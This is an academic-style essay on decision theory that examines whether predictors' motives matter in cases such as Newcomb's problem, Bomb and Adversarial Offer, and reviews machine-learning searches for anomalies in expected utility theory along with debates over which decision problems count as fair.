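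A writer on an online forum proposed that some philosophical problems arise when, and perhaps only when, you face an adversary who knows your principles. The example was Pascal's mugger, who must name a reward large enough to overcome the victim's disbelief. To do that, the mugger needs either luck or some idea of how the victim discounts big promises. Another writer replied that the adversary is the creator of the thought experiment, who chose the case to find the limits of a theory. The mugger and the predictor need not want to harm or trick anyone, and the stories don't give their motives.

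Arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose the victim's confidence in the mugger falls in proportion to the sum promised, from one in a million for $1 million to one in a billion for $1 billion. The expected reward is then always $1, so she has no reason to hand over $5 however much he promises. Now suppose her confidence only halves each time the promise quadruples. The expected reward then doubles each time, so a large enough promise will give her reason to pay. A mugger who knew her formula could calculate the sum, but one who named it by chance would give her the same reason. The designer of the case knows the formula and writes a large enough sum into the story.

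### Replacing the character with a machine

We can test whether a character's motive contributes to a theory's failure by replacing the character with a mechanism that gives the agent the same probabilities and payoffs for every option, and seeing whether the theory's recommendation changes.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) makes this replacement in Newcomb's problem. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the million in the box, or people could put the money there in response to the computer's output without realising that it had anything to do with the agent's choice. The case requires only a process whose outcome could justify a prediction, whether or not anyone makes one. The process can even run after the agent has chosen, as long as the choice doesn't affect it.

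Lewis thought that the best process of this kind was a simulation, which might use an atom-for-atom copy of the agent, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. A second person in the same position would also work, even if they didn't resemble the agent closely. For example, two prisoners may each take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Each faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. The other prisoner has interests but needn't want to predict or defeat anyone.

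Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually give the predictor no motive. Oesterheld and Conitzer, for example, call it a "being" and offer no reason for its behaviour. Whether it is a philanthropist who likes to reward restraint or an unattended computer, EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two, as long as its accuracy is the same. A spiteful being that left the opaque box empty for everyone would change EDT's advice, but only because its predictions would no longer determine what was in the box.

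EDT and CDT are bound to pass this test, since their formulas contain only probabilities and utilities. An agent who hates being cheated may mind losing a dollar to a swindler more than losing it to a faulty vending machine, but that is a difference in utility, and designers usually stipulate that the agent cares only about the money. Malice is also unnecessary in the cases where CDT gives no stable recommendation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about a "mean demon" in 1982, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* notes that the example has the same form as Death in Damascus, where Death is simply keeping his appointments.

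FDT's advice, by contrast, depends on how the prediction comes about. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines a physical process, such as a brain lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats the link between the choice and the money as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He then adds an observer who looks at the lesion, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and puts the money in. The probabilities and payoffs can stay the same, but FDT will presumably now recommend taking one box, because there is a predictor. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding another agent should matter so much, and asks what FDT would recommend if the observer only partly understood what he was doing.

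Even here, the observer's motive doesn't matter. FDT gives weight to a prediction that comes from running or modelling the agent's decision procedure, which a computer can do without wanting anything. A predictor with a mind may have no such model. MacAskill points out that if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could beat chance just by knowing where the agent comes from, and FDT would then recommend taking both. One defence of FDT is that its advice should change when the agent's way of deciding begins to affect the prediction. A different decision procedure would produce a different simulation, but it wouldn't change where the agent comes from. For FDT, then, the replacement must preserve the predictor's method as well as its accuracy.

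### When the seller knows no more than the buyer

The seller in Adversarial Offer wants the buyer's money. She also has information that he lacks, which might seem to explain his loss. Someone who has seen the lottery draw can sell a losing ticket at a price that looks fair to a buyer who hasn't, and that buyer's loss is no evidence that he reasons badly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's variant with an outside predictor rules out this explanation, because the seller knows exactly as much about the contents of the boxes as the buyer does. The outsider is as accurate as the original seller, so CDT still recommends buying a box and the buyer still loses money on average. The result would be the same if a vending machine replaced the seller and a program replaced the outsider. The buyer loses because of how CDT uses information that both parties share.

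The seller's greed affects how often the case is likely to arise, but it doesn't make CDT's answer any worse. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, anyone who can predict followers of CDT well enough has an incentive to make them this offer, whether or not she follows CDT herself. Newcomb's problem creates no such incentive. Even someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might therefore stick with CDT, because she thinks she is very unlikely ever to face Newcomb's problem and so expects to lose almost nothing.

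### Is the predictor a player?

Game theory studies choices made by several agents, each of whom has preferences and tries to anticipate the others. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez calls these choices strategic and contrasts them with parametric choices, where the environment fixes everything except the agent's own act. He classes Newcomb's problem as parametric, but Badici (2023) argues in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem* that the predictor is enough of a player for the two-prisoner version to count as a strategic game.

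Bermúdez argues that the predictor effectively knows what the agent will choose, whereas players in a game act without that knowledge. Badici answers that even a highly reliable predictor can be wrong, so reliability is not the same as knowledge. Bermúdez also denies that the predictor really chooses, since the agent's act determines what the predictor does. Badici replies that the act doesn't cause the prediction and that the predictor could have predicted otherwise. Finally, Bermúdez argues that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici grants that it doesn't care whether the agent takes one box or two, but holds that it must prefer the two outcomes in which its prediction is true to the two in which it is false.

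This gives the predictor a motive, but the motive doesn't help the agent choose. A wish to be right would explain why the forecasts are accurate, and the agent already knows that they are. Wolfgang Schwarz holds in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that games don't require a new decision theory. Other people's actions take the place of states of the world, and the agent maximises expected utility as before. A rival's preferences are then useful as evidence of what the rival will do.

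Preferences matter more when the parties will meet again. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* combines Lewis's comparison with results from game theory to conclude that the agent should take both boxes if the game is played once, but only one box if it repeats indefinitely. In a repeated game, taking both boxes in one round can cost the agent $1 million in a later round, so CDT also gives the agent a reason to forgo the extra $1,000.

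### A demon with payoffs of its own

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a predictor whose interests do shape the outcome of a single game. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed, but a demon does not. She announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses heads or tails. It gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's payoffs are these:

| Coin | Agent announces | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
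|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon predicts what the agent would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails, and it is almost never wrong. If it expects different announcements, it can work out how the coin landed from what she says. If it expects the same announcement either way, or if she announces something it didn't predict, it guesses at random.

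After heads, any sensible theory recommends Up, which pays at least 40 when Down pays nothing. The demon knows this. After tails, the value of each announcement depends on what the demon expected her to do in that situation:

- If it expected Up, it guesses at random. Up is worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34, and Down is worth (0 + 44) / 2 = 22.
- If it expected Down, it takes Up as a sign of heads, and the agent gets 40. It takes Down as a sign of tails, and she gets 44.

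EDT weights these figures by their probability given each act. Since the demon is almost certainly right, EDT compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. The agent then reveals the coin every time, getting 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

Causal theories disagree about cases like this one. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends a version that adds up the payoffs for each act across the two predictions, which gives 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down. An agent who follows it announces Up however the coin lands, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random. The agent then averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

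The demon is trying to guess correctly, not to harm the agent. It succeeds every time against a follower of EDT and half the time against a follower of Gallow's theory. Because of this aim, its guesses depend on the agent's strategy. A machine that always guessed at random couldn't replace it, because after tails Up would be worth 34 and Down 22 whatever the agent's strategy, so EDT would recommend Up too. A replacement has to respond to every strategy as the demon would, including strategies the agent never adopts. A computer that followed the demon's rules could do that, and the two theories would still disagree.

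The designer of the case chose the prize of 400. If the prize is any positive amount x, each theory recommends the same choices as before, and the demon's payoffs don't depend on x. But the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, while the follower of EDT averages 42 whatever x is, so the follower of Gallow's theory earns more only if x is greater than 60. If Weatherson had written 50 instead of 400, everyone in the story would have behaved the same way, but the follower of EDT would have averaged more.

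### Bomb, and the same case as ransomware

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but he has to pay $100 to take it. A long-dead predictor simulated him to find out which box he would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted he would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted he would take Left. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. He is the only person left in the universe, and he knows that he will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

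CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, the predictor would have put no bomb in the box, and the agent would save $100. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

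Defenders of FDT judge dispositions by the odds before the prediction. An agent disposed to take Left dies once in a trillion trillion such encounters and otherwise loses nothing, while an agent disposed to take Right pays $100 every time. In expectation, the disposition to take Left is better unless the agent values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of this as something like cooperation with one's past self, which would be a consideration separate from decision theory. That account does not depend on the predictor's interests.

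In 2026, a decision theorist argued in an online essay that Bomb is really a game between two players. The argument starts from the predictor's note. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast out of his sight. Bomb's predictor can't work like this if her note is to be informative. She doesn't know what to write until the simulation has finished, but the simulated agent needs to read the note before he chooses. So she has to predict what he *would* do if he read a note saying there was a bomb, and her prediction may lead her not to give him that note.

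According to the essay, a predictor who acts on what someone would have done is in effect another player choosing a best response. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers learn to make fairer offers because they can predict how the other person would respond to a greedy one. The essay also claims that one can always redescribe such a predictor as an agent who maximises utility, without changing its behaviour.

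Bomb then becomes a story about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to placing the bomb. The company can pay $100 and recover the data, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss, which corresponds to taking Left when the bomb is there. The ransomware version adds only that a refusal also hurts the extortionist, through wasted effort, bad publicity and trouble with the police. She therefore predicts the company's response before she acts, and she attacks and leaves a note only if she expects it to pay.

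The attacker targets companies that follow CDT because they would pay. She almost never attacks a company that follows FDT, because it would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times she attacks one by mistake, and it refuses and loses its data. The essay treats this loss as a consequence of following a good policy. It says FDT's critics are judging the one branch where things go wrong while its defenders are judging the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right.

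The extortionist's motive doesn't change what any of the theories recommends, even though refusing to pay a criminal sounds more sensible than setting off a bomb. Once the note has arrived, CDT and EDT still favour paying and FDT still favours refusing. The claim that one can always redescribe the predictor as maximising utility also proves little, since one could redescribe a thermostat as an agent who prefers 20°C. If a player and a mechanism can behave identically, that is a reason to expect the replacement test to work.

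The extortionist's motive in the ransomware story lets us fill in a detail that Bomb leaves out. In Bomb, the agent might find no note, a note that predicts Left or a note that predicts Right. He can take either box in each situation, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. MacAskill doesn't specify how the predictor would treat someone who takes Left when there is no note but Right when he reads about a bomb, and FDT's advice could depend on the answer. The extortionist wants money, so she would attack anyone who pays after an attack, whatever that person does when left alone.

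### What a motive can change

A motive can also change what the agent should believe. Suppose a stranger offers the buyer two boxes at $1 each and doesn't explain how she filled them. If she is raising money for a school, he has no reason to think that his choosing a box is evidence that it's empty. If she makes her living by outguessing customers, he should suspect that whichever box attracts him is the empty one. In Adversarial Offer, however, he already knows how she filled the boxes and how accurate she is, so finding out that she is greedy shouldn't change what he believes about the contents, unless it makes him doubt the rules.

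The predictor's motives matter again when the agent considers a change of policy, because two predictors with the same record can respond to it very differently. A program that predicts purchases from last year's records may be right 75% of the time today, and so may a seller who depends on her predictions for a living. If the buyer changes his habits, the program will keep making the old predictions, while the seller has a reason to study him and adjust.

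The same consideration can reverse CDT's advice about a ransom. Suppose the demand is $100 and the data are worth $1,000 to the company. If nothing further will happen, CDT recommends paying. But an extortionist who wants money may return to companies that have paid before. If paying now would lead to ten more demands of $100, and the company would meet them all, paying would cost $1,100 in total, so CDT recommends refusing. This calculation does not apply in Bomb, because the predictor is dead and the agent is alone in the universe.

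## Can the search for cases that defeat a theory be automated?

Designers of decision problems have mostly worked by hand. Oesterheld and Conitzer, for instance, reached their cases against CDT through algebra and trial and error. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) programmed a computer to do much of this work. They sought cases against the claim that people maximise expected utility, the rule that CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend in some form. Their example of a well-designed case is one that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

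### Two menus that no utility function fits

Allais's case has two menus, each offering a choice between two lotteries. In a later version that uses dollars instead of francs, the prizes are as follows:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| B1 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| B2 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

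Many people choose A1 from menu A, which makes them certain of a million, and B2 from menu B. Expected utility can explain either choice alone, because it leaves the agent free to value money as she likes. But the same utility function, u, has to explain both. If she prefers A1 to A2, then

u($1m) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from each side gives

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($5m)

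If she prefers B2 to B1, then

0.90 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) gives

0.01 × u($0) + 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

This is the opposite of what her choice from menu A implied, so no utility function fits both choices. The choices conflict because the two lotteries in each menu pay the same in the 89% column, so that column cancels out, and the rest of menu A is identical to the rest of menu B.

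Allais designed the menus from his intuition about how people choose, and later experiments found that people did choose as he expected. Similar cases led Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to develop prospect theory, in which people respond to distorted versions of the probabilities. Mullainathan and Rambachan call such a case an anomaly, which is a set of choices that a theory cannot explain together, although it can explain any smaller part of the set.

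### The falsifier's game

A program that looks for anomalies needs a precise description of the theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan treat a theory as the set of choice rules it allows. Expected utility allows one rule for each possible utility function. They prove that any theory that rules something out and meets a few other mild conditions has at least one anomaly. This means only that some conceivable set of answers would contradict the theory, and people may never give those answers.

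They then describe the search as a game, which we can picture as a contest between two people. A falsifier proposes n menus. A defender of the theory sees what people choose from them and picks the allowed rule that fits those choices best. The falsifier gains the average error that remains, and the defender loses the same amount. The falsifier's best score is

max over menus x1, …, xn of [ min over allowed rules f of (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xi), f*(xi)) ]

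Here f*(x) is the share of people who choose the second lottery from menu x, and f(x) is the share that the defender's rule implies. The loss is zero when the two agree and positive when they differ.

Suppose that everyone makes the usual choices from Allais's menus, and that the defender loses one point for each wrong answer. If the falsifier proposes only menu A, the defender names a cautious utility function and loses nothing. If she proposes only menu B, he names a bolder one and again loses nothing. If she proposes both, his best rule gets one choice wrong, so he loses an average of 1/2 point. The program starts with n = 1 and raises n until the falsifier's score is positive. Stopping there ensures that the set contains no unnecessary choices.

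Nobody has observed what people choose from every possible menu, so Mullainathan and Rambachan train a neural network on choices that people have made and use its predictions in place of f*. They also need a way to find good menus among infinitely many. Their method, gradient descent-ascent, works like this:

1. Start with randomly generated menus.
2. Find the utility function that best fits the network's predictions for those menus. This is the descent, because it makes the error as small as possible.
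3. Keep that utility function fixed, and change the prizes and probabilities slightly in whatever direction increases the error fastest. This is the ascent.
4. Return to step 2 with the new menus, and repeat.

Let θ stand for the settings that define the utility function, E for the average error and η for the size of a step. One round is then

θ(new) = the θ that minimises E(x, θ)

x(new) = x + η × ∇E(x, θ(new))

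where ∇E is the gradient, the direction in which changes to the menus increase the error fastest. The defender has to refit in every round. Otherwise, the program might find menus that defeat one utility function but pose no difficulty for someone slightly more cautious.

Computer scientists use similar methods to find flaws in image classifiers and have produced pictures of pigs that a network labels as airliners. The search stops when small changes no longer help, which may happen before it finds the best result, so the program runs from thousands of starting points.

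When a network stands in for real people, its errors can distort the results. Mullainathan and Rambachan prove that, apart from errors in the optimisation, the falsifier's score can be wrong by at most a constant times the network's largest error on any menu. A network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few unusual menus. A search for the greatest disagreement between network and theory may well select those menus, so its results need checking against real choices.

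### Menus that the theory treats alike

Allais's second menu differs from his first only in the 89% column, where the prize changes from $1 million to nothing for both lotteries. An agent who maximises expected utility will choose as before, whatever her utility function. The falsifier's game doesn't exploit this relation between the menus, but Mullainathan and Rambachan's second procedure looks for changes of this kind, which should make no difference according to the theory but do affect what people choose.

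It starts from a single menu and calculates how small changes to the prizes and probabilities would alter the network's prediction. It then removes any part of the change that would matter under some utility function, and moves the menu a short way in the direction that remains:

x(new) = x − η × Proj(∇f̂(x) | N(x))

The gradient ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which the network's prediction rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the prediction fall. N(x) contains the directions in which none of the theory's allowed rules changes, and Proj keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in N(x). In practice, the program samples many utility functions and removes any part of the gradient that would affect one of them. After enough steps, it may reach a menu where the theory implies the same choice as before but the network predicts a different one.

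*Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) uses an example about mug shots to explain why such pairs are useful. An algorithm had learned to predict from a defendant's photograph whether a judge would detain him. A face with a high predicted risk of detention differs from one with a low risk in age, hair, lighting and much else, so it is hard to see which difference matters. Altering a single photograph just enough to change the prediction makes the relevant feature easier to spot. Allais's menus are informative for much the same reason.

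### Known anomalies and new ones

Mullainathan and Rambachan first tested both procedures on simulated people who followed prospect theory, giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. These people were therefore bound to violate expected utility in some ways that economists already knew. For each of three simulated people, the falsifier's procedure started from 25,000 random menus and the second procedure from 15,000. The researchers then discarded any result that some increasing utility function could explain, which left 309 anomalies.

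They then turned to real choices. The Choices13K dataset, which Peterson and colleagues collected, has 13,006 randomly generated menus and over a million choices by 14,711 online workers, who made them for real money. Mullainathan and Rambachan used the 9,831 menus that had no unknown probabilities and no correlation between the two lotteries' payoffs. They trained a small network on 8,831 of these menus and tested it on the other 1,000. Its mean squared error was about 0.014, so it typically missed the share of people choosing a lottery by some 12 percentage points. This was a clear improvement on expected utility. From the network's predictions, the procedures generated 881 anomalies among lotteries with two prizes:

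| Kind of anomaly | Simulated people | Network trained on real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated consequence effect | 129 | 36 |
| Reverse dominated consequence effect | 46 | 20 |
| Strict dominance effect | 46 | 72 |
| Choice of a dominated lottery | 83 | 753 |
| Other | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 309 | 881 |

A dominated lottery is worse than the alternative whatever the agent's attitude to risk. One simulated person preferred $8.17 for certain to a lottery that paid either $9.03 or $9.70. Such a choice from a single menu is enough to contradict expected utility theory, as long as the agent prefers more money to less.

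The other named kinds each involve two menus with the same prizes but different probabilities. In the dominated consequence effect, both lotteries get worse from one menu to the next, and people switch to the one that got worse by more. One simulated person preferred $6.71 for certain to an 87% chance of $8.64 with $5.72 otherwise. In the next menu, the certain payment became an 89% chance of $6.71 with $6.44 otherwise, and the chance of $8.64 fell to 66%. The simulated person now chose the second lottery, even though it had got worse by more, because losing certainty changed the distorted probabilities more than the fall from 87% to 66% did.

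This category includes a well-known anomaly, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second menu divides both chances of winning by four, so expected utility implies that the choice should not change. The procedures found this pattern without being told to look for it. They could not have found Allais's original pair of menus in this search, because lottery A2 has three prizes.

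The reverse dominated consequence effect and the strict dominance effect were new, as far as Mullainathan and Rambachan know. In the reverse effect, both lotteries improve and people switch to the one that has improved less. The strict dominance effect is stranger, as this example from a simulated person shows:

| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | $7.17 for certain |
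| Menu B | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 |

The simulated person chose the second lottery from menu A and the first from menu B. But menu B's first lottery is worse than menu A's, and its second is better. An agent who preferred the second lottery in menu A therefore has even more reason to choose it from menu B, whatever her utility function.

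For lotteries with three prizes, the procedures generated another 1,982 anomalies, of which 1,634 were choices of dominated lotteries. Another 128 resembled the strict dominance effect. In one of these, the network predicted that most people would take $4.63 for certain over an 85% chance of at least $6.17 with $4.30 otherwise. This is hard to believe because the certain payment only protects them from a 15% chance of getting 33 cents less. The prediction may reflect something surprising about people, or it may be wrong.

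### The paid experiment

To test whether people make such choices, Mullainathan and Rambachan selected 30 of the two-prize anomalies and 30 of the three-prize ones, leaving out dominated lotteries. They divided these among four online surveys with 258, 266, 260 and 263 respondents. Each survey presented 15 anomalies as 30 questions in random order. Respondents received $4, and those who passed the attention checks could also win a prize from one of the lotteries they had chosen.

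The average share of respondents who made the pair of choices that expected utility forbids was between about 6% and 15%, depending on the kind of anomaly. The 2024 text and its appendix give different exact figures. For the dominated consequence effect, the text gives 11.4% and the appendix 8.4%; for the strict dominance effect, the text gives 8.5% and the appendix 14.5%. The appendix's figures fit better with the rest of the results, which also put the strict dominance effect well ahead. For the three-prize anomalies, the text and appendix both give about 7%.

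The violation rates for famous anomalies are not much higher than these when people choose for real money. Mullainathan and Rambachan cite rates of 16% for the Allais paradox, 15.6% for the common ratio effect and 8.3% for a version of that effect in which one option is certain. After a strict statistical correction for testing many anomalies at once, the violation rate was still above zero for 26 of the 30 two-prize anomalies and 22 of the 30 three-prize ones.

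A rate above zero is easy to reach, because people sometimes pick the wrong lottery by accident. Suppose a respondent's true preferences fit expected utility, but she makes a mistake 8% of the time. If a mistake in one particular choice would produce the forbidden pair, she will give that pair about 7% of the time (0.08 × 0.92). Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often respondents would have to make mistakes to explain the results. The median estimate was 4.5% for the reverse dominated consequence effect, 8.1% for the dominated consequence effect, 13.7% for the strict dominance effect and 6.1% for the three-prize anomalies. For a few individual anomalies, the estimate was nearly 20%. Careless answers could plausibly account for many of the smaller violations, but less easily for the largest.

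The same doubt applies to the older anomalies. In the experiment that found a common ratio effect in 15.6% of respondents, 12.9% made the opposite pair of choices, which also violates expected utility theory.

In the abstract of a September 2025 version, Mullainathan and Rambachan again report their main result, that violation rates are similar to those for the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect. In a CV from May 2026, Rambachan (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in the economics journal *Econometrica*, and Mullainathan and Rambachan (2026) released its replication package the same month.

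### Behaviour and rationality

The falsifier scores points when a theory's predictions differ from what people do, or from what a network predicts they will do. These mismatches therefore count against expected utility as a descriptive theory, but not necessarily as a normative one.

The most common anomaly in the table illustrates this difference. A theory of how people behave should account for their choices of dominated lotteries, but those choices are no reason to think it is rational to take $8.17 when the alternative pays at least $9.03.

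Allais's menus are harder to judge. A respondent who sees that both options in each menu pay the same in the 89% column may change one of her answers, or she may stand by both and reject the theory. A network trained only on people's initial choices cannot predict which she will do.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Inversion Problem* that accurate predictions of behaviour can distract us from the equally important question of what people want. They imagine a smart pantry that learns your preferences from what you eat and keeps your kitchen stocked. Even if its predictions are excellent, it could make it harder for someone to give up biscuits by restocking them.

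A falsifier for normative theories would need to predict considered judgements instead. In *Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues describe reflective equilibrium as what people would choose if they used their most considered judgement and all the information available. They hope algorithms can help people get closer to it. But training a network to predict such judgements would require thousands of them, across many kinds of decision problem. Opinion on Newcomb's problem is divided, so the network would presumably predict a split. The falsifier could then count the problem against both CDT, for recommending two boxes, and EDT, for recommending one, which would not help anyone choose between them.

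A program could avoid judgements by scoring cases in money. It could look for cases like Adversarial Offer by varying the price, the prize and the seller's accuracy. The defender of CDT would then choose the buyer's beliefs about the prediction instead of a utility function. Oesterheld and Conitzer show algebraically that the buyer would lose money on average whatever beliefs the defender chose. A guaranteed loss, like the one in their Dutch book, would be a less controversial score than an average loss.

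### Selected menus and sampled menus

Even as tests of behaviour, anomalies don't show how often a theory fails. The 309 anomalies for simulated people came from 120,000 starting menus, but the ratio isn't a failure rate, because the procedures altered the menus step by step to find anomalies. With more starting menus, they would probably have found more.

The mix of anomalies is also a poor guide to how common each kind is. Choices of dominated lotteries make up 85% of the two-prize anomalies that came from real data, whereas Mullainathan and Rambachan report that such choices occur on 14% of the menus in Choices13K. The 14% is a better estimate of how common the problem is, because Peterson and colleagues generated those menus at random to cover a wide range of possible lotteries. Even so, randomly generated lotteries may not resemble the risks people face in ordinary life.

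Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure of average performance called completeness:

Completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a crude prediction, for example that people value a lottery at its average payout. If the baseline error is 10, the theory's error is 4 and the lowest achievable error is 2, the theory removes 6 of the 8 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 75%. Prospect theory comes close to 100% in predicting how much people value lotteries with two prizes. A theory can do this well on average and still have anomalies, since a few large errors hardly affect an average over many lotteries.

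A theory can also achieve high completeness just by being flexible enough to fit almost any data, so Liang recommends checking how well it fits randomly generated data too. On a scale from 0 (the theory can fit anything) to 1 (it fits the random data no better than the baseline), a popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 for two-prize lotteries. Its success with those lotteries is therefore weak evidence that it describes how people think about risk.

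*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2016) responds to a common criticism of research on decision-making, that it draws attention to interesting anomalies but rarely helps to forecast behaviour. Its model assumes that people rely on small samples of possible outcomes, and predicts choices surprisingly well. A forecaster needs a theory that performs well across the problems people are likely to meet, and a collection of a theory's worst failures is a poor guide to whether it does.

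The choice of test cases can also make a theory look better than it is. Liang describes work with Drew Fudenberg on a simple theory of how people play games, which assumes that each player plays as well as possible, as if their opponent picked moves at random. It predicted the results of existing experiments very well, but researchers had chosen the games, which might have shared some special structure. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to recognise games where the theory would do badly, generated new games of that kind and paid people to play them. The theory predicted the players' behaviour poorly, although that behaviour followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

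In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique study a related problem. Someone who wants to promote a theory presents experimental evidence for it to a sceptic, who has to ask whether any result could have counted against the theory. If the experiment has too few choice problems, the theory may fit every possible set of answers, in which case its success is not evidence for it.

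## If every theory can be made to lose, which losses count against it?

For any decision theory X and any rival Y, we can imagine a rich eccentric who reads her visitors' minds, gives $1 million to those who follow Y and gives nothing to anyone else. Followers of X leave with nothing whatever they do. So no theory can bring its followers the highest payoff in every decision problem, and Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that it isn't realistic to demand this of a decision theory.

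If an eccentric pays people for following theory Y, the money is no evidence that Y gives better advice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Its advice is usually terrible, but a predictor could reward exactly the people who follow it. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares such cases to a flu drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the real drug. Patients on the placebo would do better, but nobody would conclude that the drug doesn't work.

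### Which problems are fair?

One response is to judge theories only on fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in that problem. A predictor may reward her for the act it predicts, but not for the reasoning behind the act or for what she would do in some other problem. Greene proposes a similar condition, "theory-extensionality", which requires that the rule for giving rewards not refer essentially to the agent's decision theory.

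Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the contents of the opaque box depend only on the choice that the predictor expects. Followers of EDT and FDT reason differently but both get the million, as would anyone else who predictably took only the opaque box, whatever their reason.

Supporters of CDT needn't accept this verdict. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that they can say the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. FDT does best in fair problems under a particular reading of "depends", but Schwarz thinks that reading is tailored to FDT and sees no neutral criterion that would give the same result.

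The condition also fails to remove every problem that a designer can aim at a particular theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a choice between two boxes, of which the agent may take only one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it in this very problem, and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The agent knows this rule. X can give three answers:

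- If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a follower who takes it does worse than someone who takes the transparent one.

Everyone who faces this problem finds the same contents in the boxes, and each act pays the same amount whoever performs it. Whoever sets up the boxes doesn't have to examine the agent, only work out what X recommends, which must be possible if people can follow X.

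Suppose X is EDT. A follower who knows she follows EDT can reason that taking the opaque box would be a sign that EDT permits it, and therefore that the box is empty. So she takes the $1,000 and leaves $2,000 behind. Someone who follows a different theory has no reason to infer this from her own choice.

Skalse considers the reply that the two agents face different problems because they assign different probabilities to what is in the box. But a similar difference can arise in Newcomb's problem. If a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT each know which theory they follow, they can predict their own choices and infer different contents for the opaque box. Anyone who defends X with this reply may therefore have to give up comparing how much money the two make in Newcomb's problem.

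Yudkowsky and Soares recognise the difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent, and suggest that a fair comparison would have each agent play against a copy of herself, but they don't know how to do this in general. Nobody has yet defined fairness precisely, and on the informal definition no theory wins every fair problem.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers taunted his side by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument behind the taunt is that both sides can foresee that one-boxers will end up richer, and a theory seems to give bad advice if it foreseeably leaves its followers poorer.

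Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed and added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. Greene finds Gibbard and Harper's reply misleading if it means that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, since the predictor rewards one-boxing whether or not it is irrational. Greene thinks supporters of CDT should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

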